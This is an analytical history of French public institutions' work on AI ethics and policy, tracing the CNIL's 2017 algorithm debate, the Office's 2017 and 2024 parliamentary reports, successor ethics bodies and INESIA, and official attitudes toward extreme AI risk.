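The CNIL opened its public debate on algorithms on 23 January 2017, seven weeks before the Office adopted the de Ganay–Gillot report, so the report cannot have prompted it. The Digital Republic law had given the CNIL the task of leading such debates the previous October, and the CNIL chose algorithms and AI as its subject for 2017.

People at the time already saw the Office's inquiry and the CNIL's work as parallel efforts. The introduction to a conference on AI in CyberCercle's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), dated February, before the report came out, lists both with the government's new initiative as signs that several institutions had had the same intuition in the autumn of 2016.

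### The debate and its results

The CNIL ran most of the debate through other organisations, which it invited to hold their own events and report what they had heard. In the CNIL's final report, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"), Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017) counted 60 partners, including the insurers' federation, trade unions and the culture ministry. Between late March and early October, the partners held 45 events, 27 of them in Paris and four across the Atlantic, and about 3,000 people attended.

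Most of the speakers were experts, so the CNIL also brought 37 ordinary citizens together in Montpellier for a day in October. In the 2017 report, de Ganay and Gillot had expected that people who understood AI better would fear it less. In Montpellier, the share of participants who saw algorithms mainly as a source of error rose during the day from 23% to 32%. That is a difference of only about three people, and a day spent on ethical problems would probably make most people warier. The participants were not hostile to the technology in principle, but 84% wanted an independent body to test algorithms scientifically, as regulators test medicines before they go on sale. This is much stricter than anything the rapporteurs proposed.

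A poll that the CNIL commissioned in January 2017 also supports the rapporteurs. It found that 83% of French adults had heard of algorithms, but 52% did not know precisely what they were.

The CNIL presented its conclusions on 15 December 2017. Villani attended, as did Mounir Mahjoubi, the junior minister for digital affairs, according to the press release, CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017). The conclusions rest on two principles:

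- **Fairness ("loyauté").** The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, had proposed in 2014 that online platforms should rank content honestly and not for purposes foreign to their users' interests. The CNIL wanted to extend this to all algorithms and to the interests of whole communities. For example, a system that helps doctors choose treatments should not give too much weight to filling hospital beds efficiently.
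- **Vigilance.** Systems that learn from data can change in ways their designers did not foresee, and nobody in the long chain from developer to user sees the whole. The CNIL therefore wanted everyone in the chain to keep questioning how the system works and what it does.

The CNIL made six recommendations. It called for training designers, professional users and citizens in ethics, explaining more clearly how algorithms work, and designing interfaces that leave people more control. It also called for a national platform for auditing algorithms, more research on ethical AI, and a stronger ethics function inside companies.

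Several of the CNIL's recommendations resemble proposals in the de Ganay–Gillot report, which had also asked for ethics teaching, computing in schools and research on explaining algorithms. Both texts call for more women in the field. The audit platform has no real counterpart among the report's fifteen proposals. Other regulators were already asking the CNIL for help because they could not inspect algorithms themselves, so the CNIL had its own practical reason to suggest the platform.

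### Whether the CNIL used the report

Demiaux and Si Abdallah name the Office twice, both times in a list of nine institutions whose work they had used, including the White House, Inria and France IA. They do not give the 2017 report's title or name its rapporteurs, although they mention Mady Delvaux's European report by name when discussing the law of robots. The list makes it very probable that the CNIL's team used the Office's report, but it does not show that any particular idea came from it.

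On regulation, the two texts differ in emphasis. De Ganay and Gillot saw no urgency to legislate in 2017. Demiaux and Si Abdallah objected to the common argument that it was too early to regulate algorithms, because French law had done so for about forty years. The 1978 data protection act forbids fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for a person. They admitted that broad exceptions had since greatly weakened this rule, and they wondered whether people should review batches of automated decisions rather than each one.

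The CNIL and the rapporteurs disagreed less in practice than it appears. The CNIL left open whether most of its recommendations should become law or remain voluntary, and the rapporteurs accepted that the law would eventually have to adapt.

### Proposal 4 and the bodies that followed

Proposal 4 called for a new national institute to lead public debate on the ethics of AI. The CNIL had already begun to lead such a debate when the Office voted for the proposal. The CNIL's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, denied wanting any monopoly on digital ethics in her preface to the CNIL's report, but wrote that digital technology was not a sector one could hand to a small ethics committee, however competent its members. Demiaux and Si Abdallah added that no single committee could gather the expertise needed for fields as different as health, marketing and security.

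The objection has some force, but the CNIL also had an interest in raising it, since a new institute might have taken over a task Parliament had only just given the CNIL. The objection also does not fully apply to proposal 4, because de Ganay and Gillot wanted their institute to have a broad membership and involve the public.

Villani had both texts to work from. CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), a press release for the English version of its report, describes the report as a contribution to his mission, and he had thanked the CNIL in his foreword. He nevertheless recommended a dedicated ethics committee, as the rapporteurs had and the CNIL had not. His agreement with the rapporteurs here is better evidence of their influence than a point on which all his sources agreed. But it is far from proof, because he had his own reason for not relying on the CNIL, which he thought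 would face conflicts of interest.

Three public bodies created since then do part of what proposal 4 described:

- **The pilot committee on digital ethics (2019).** Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked the national bioethics committee to set it up, and it began work in December 2019. The likeliest route from the 2017 report to this committee runs through Villani's recommendation. But the government attached it to the bioethics committee, which was one of the options Villani had weighed and not the separate institute that the rapporteurs wanted. Laurence Devillers, who had discussed an AI ethics committee with the rapporteurs, became a member, so the idea also had supporters who did not need the report to promote it.
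- **The permanent committee (2024).** A decree of May 2024 replaced the pilot with the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique, a national advisory committee on digital ethics. The simplest explanation is that the government wanted to continue an experiment that it thought had worked. A direct link to a report then seven years old would need a document to support it, and none is known.
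- **INESIA (2025).** The government announced this national institute for the evaluation and security of AI on 31 January 2025. It coordinates four existing bodies, including Inria and the national cybersecurity agency, and has no legal existence of its own. It evaluates AI models and studies risks to national security, which is technical work and quite unlike leading a public debate on ethics.

INESIA is closer to the CNIL's audit platform than to proposal 4, although the CNIL was mainly concerned with discrimination and legal compliance. The idea for INESIA more likely came from abroad, since Britain and the United States had founded AI safety institutes in late 2023 and France joined an international network of them in 2024. No known document connects INESIA to the 2017 report.

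### The Office's second report

The Office returned to AI as a whole in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The governing bureaus of both chambers asked it to study the new developments, a rare joint request that marked the Office's fortieth anniversary. The Office appointed four rapporteurs from four political tendencies. One of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in July 2024 and could no longer sign the report.

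The other three presented their work on 28 November 2024, and OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024) contains the minutes. Senator Patrick Chaize called the 2017 report "pionnier" (pioneering) and said that he and his colleagues had wanted to extend its inquiries. Senator Corinne Narassiguin recalled that de Ganay and Gillot had asked for AI systems that were as transparent and safe as possible. She was talking about malicious software and the theft of sensitive data, whereas they had been thinking more of malfunctions and opaque decisions.

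The minutes contain a less obvious trace of the earlier report. Narassiguin said that transhumanism rested on a sort of denial of human nature, almost exactly what Gillot had told the Office in March 2017. Perhaps the new rapporteurs or the Office's staff had gone back to the old text. Either way, the 2017 report seems to have influenced the Office's later work more clearly than it did most of the government's decisions.

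The deputy Alexandre Sabatou claimed no credit for the Office when he recounted the history of the national strategy. He said that President Macron had based the strategy on Villani's report and that the government had "purely and simply" abandoned France IA. That is a fair description of what happened to the France IA plan, but it is too strong for the plan's ideas, since three of its working-group rapporteurs had gone on to join Villani's team.

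Sabatou severely criticized the government's management of the strategy. He said that the national coordinator had no real authority, that the post had often changed holders and had repeatedly been vacant, and that in practice the strategy followed the president's announcements. He cited the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, which had judged the results insufficient in April 2023 and found that France had continued to slip internationally since 2018. The audit office's findings support his criticism, which might otherwise be expected from an opposition deputy.

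Many of the eighteen recommendations return to subjects from the 2017 report. The rapporteurs wanted AI training for schoolchildren, students, workers and the general public, with Finland as a model. Sabatou described the "démystification" of AI as an important first step. They also wanted more support for public research, which they thought had fallen far behind private research. De Ganay and Gillot had asked for much the same in proposals 6, 12 and 14, so the Office considered these aims still unmet seven years later.

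The new rapporteurs also remained wary of early regulation. Sabatou agreed with a colleague that it handicapped European companies, and he preferred global rules under the United Nations. In 2017 Jean-Yves Le Déaut had asked about an international agreement on AI, perhaps under UNESCO, but received no real answer. The new rapporteurs recommended a similar idea, though Narassiguin admitted that no binding framework would emerge soon.

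The last recommendation was for the Office itself to regularly monitor and evaluate the government's AI policy. The law committee of the National Assembly had made the same request. De Ganay had suggested something similar in April 2018, and Villani had agreed. Yet more than six years later, Sabatou described the strategy as unmonitored.

There is no clear sign that the Office had received a permanent mandate of this kind by late 2026. The CNIL told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that Parliament had heard it 36 times in 2024 and 2025. Only two of those hearings were before the Office. This is weak evidence that the Office had not become Parliament's main forum for digital policy, since those two hearings may not have concerned AI and the Office could have followed the subject through other witnesses.

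### Official views of extreme risk

De Ganay and Gillot called the imminence of superintelligence a fantasy in 2017. The CNIL took a similar position that December. Demiaux and Si Abdallah left strong AI out of their inquiry and described it as a vision fed by Hollywood and by famous figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They wrote that the most competent voices dismissed such forecasts as fantasies at best, or even as lies meant to distract the public from discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

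It was reasonable to leave the subject out of a debate about algorithms already in use, especially as the partners had shown little interest in it. The verdict on the forecasts is harder to defend. Demiaux and Si Abdallah relied on a few French computer scientists, mainly Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. They also quoted Gérard Berry, a professor at the Collège de France, who said he did not know when machines would become autonomous. His uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it does not show that an early date is a fantasy.

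The CNIL did not necessarily take its view from the Office. Villani expressed much the same view in 2018, and he and the rapporteurs of 2017 and 2024 all cited Yann LeCun. French institutions were consulting a small group of like-minded experts, which is enough to explain why they agreed.

By 2024 the language had softened a little. Narassiguin told the Office that an artificial general intelligence surpassing human abilities was an uncertain and remote hypothesis. In the published summary of *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) described it only as uncertain. They argued that its scientific basis, including the "scaling laws" (observed regularities in how models improve with more data and computing power), was fragile. They also cited LeCun's opinion that current systems lacked common sense and real autonomy.

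"Uncertain" is easier to defend than "remote". At the same meeting, Pierre Henriet, the Office's first vice-president, said that a technological revolution had occurred in the six years since Villani's report and that another might come in the next six. If he was right, the Office had little reason to be confident about what was remote.

The rapporteurs were weaker on the people who worry about extreme risk. Narassiguin said that these people often favoured transhumanist solutions, and gave Musk as her example. AFCIA, which the Office had heard from in 2016, was a clear counterexample. This French association wanted to ban AI research and did not want to merge people with machines.

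When the Office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, asked about a moratorium, she called the idea totally illusory because any company in the world could invest in AI. She added that Musk had asked for one while trying to catch up with his competitors. His motives may well have been mixed, but the danger could be real regardless. The open letter he signed in March 2023, from the same institute as the 2015 letter, proposed only a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Few companies could afford to train such systems, so her practical objection is weaker against this pause than against a general moratorium.

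Two members raised related doubts. Senator Daniel Salmon pointed out that countries had managed to impose limits on genetics. The deputy Joël Bruneau asked about energy use and whether AI was still a tool if it might come to direct itself. The rapporteurs answered only his question about energy.

The Office's rapporteurs wanted the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to drop what they saw as an exclusive focus on risk since the first summit, in Britain in 2023. President Macron had already chosen five broader themes: AI in the public interest, work, culture, trust and global governance. Safety could come under trust, but extreme risk was not a separate theme. Yet the government announced INESIA ten days before the summit, which suggests that it took at least some risks from advanced models seriously enough to want its own evaluations.

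French critics think this is too little. Pause IA campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group in Paris, helped launch an international call in September 2025 for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their best argument is that governments need years to build expertise and negotiate rules, so they may start too late if they wait until the danger is certain. This applies even if superintelligence is not close. The Office's record supports the argument, since more than seven years passed between its two general reports on AI.

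Narassiguin, like de Ganay and Gillot before her, did not say how many years she had in mind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.
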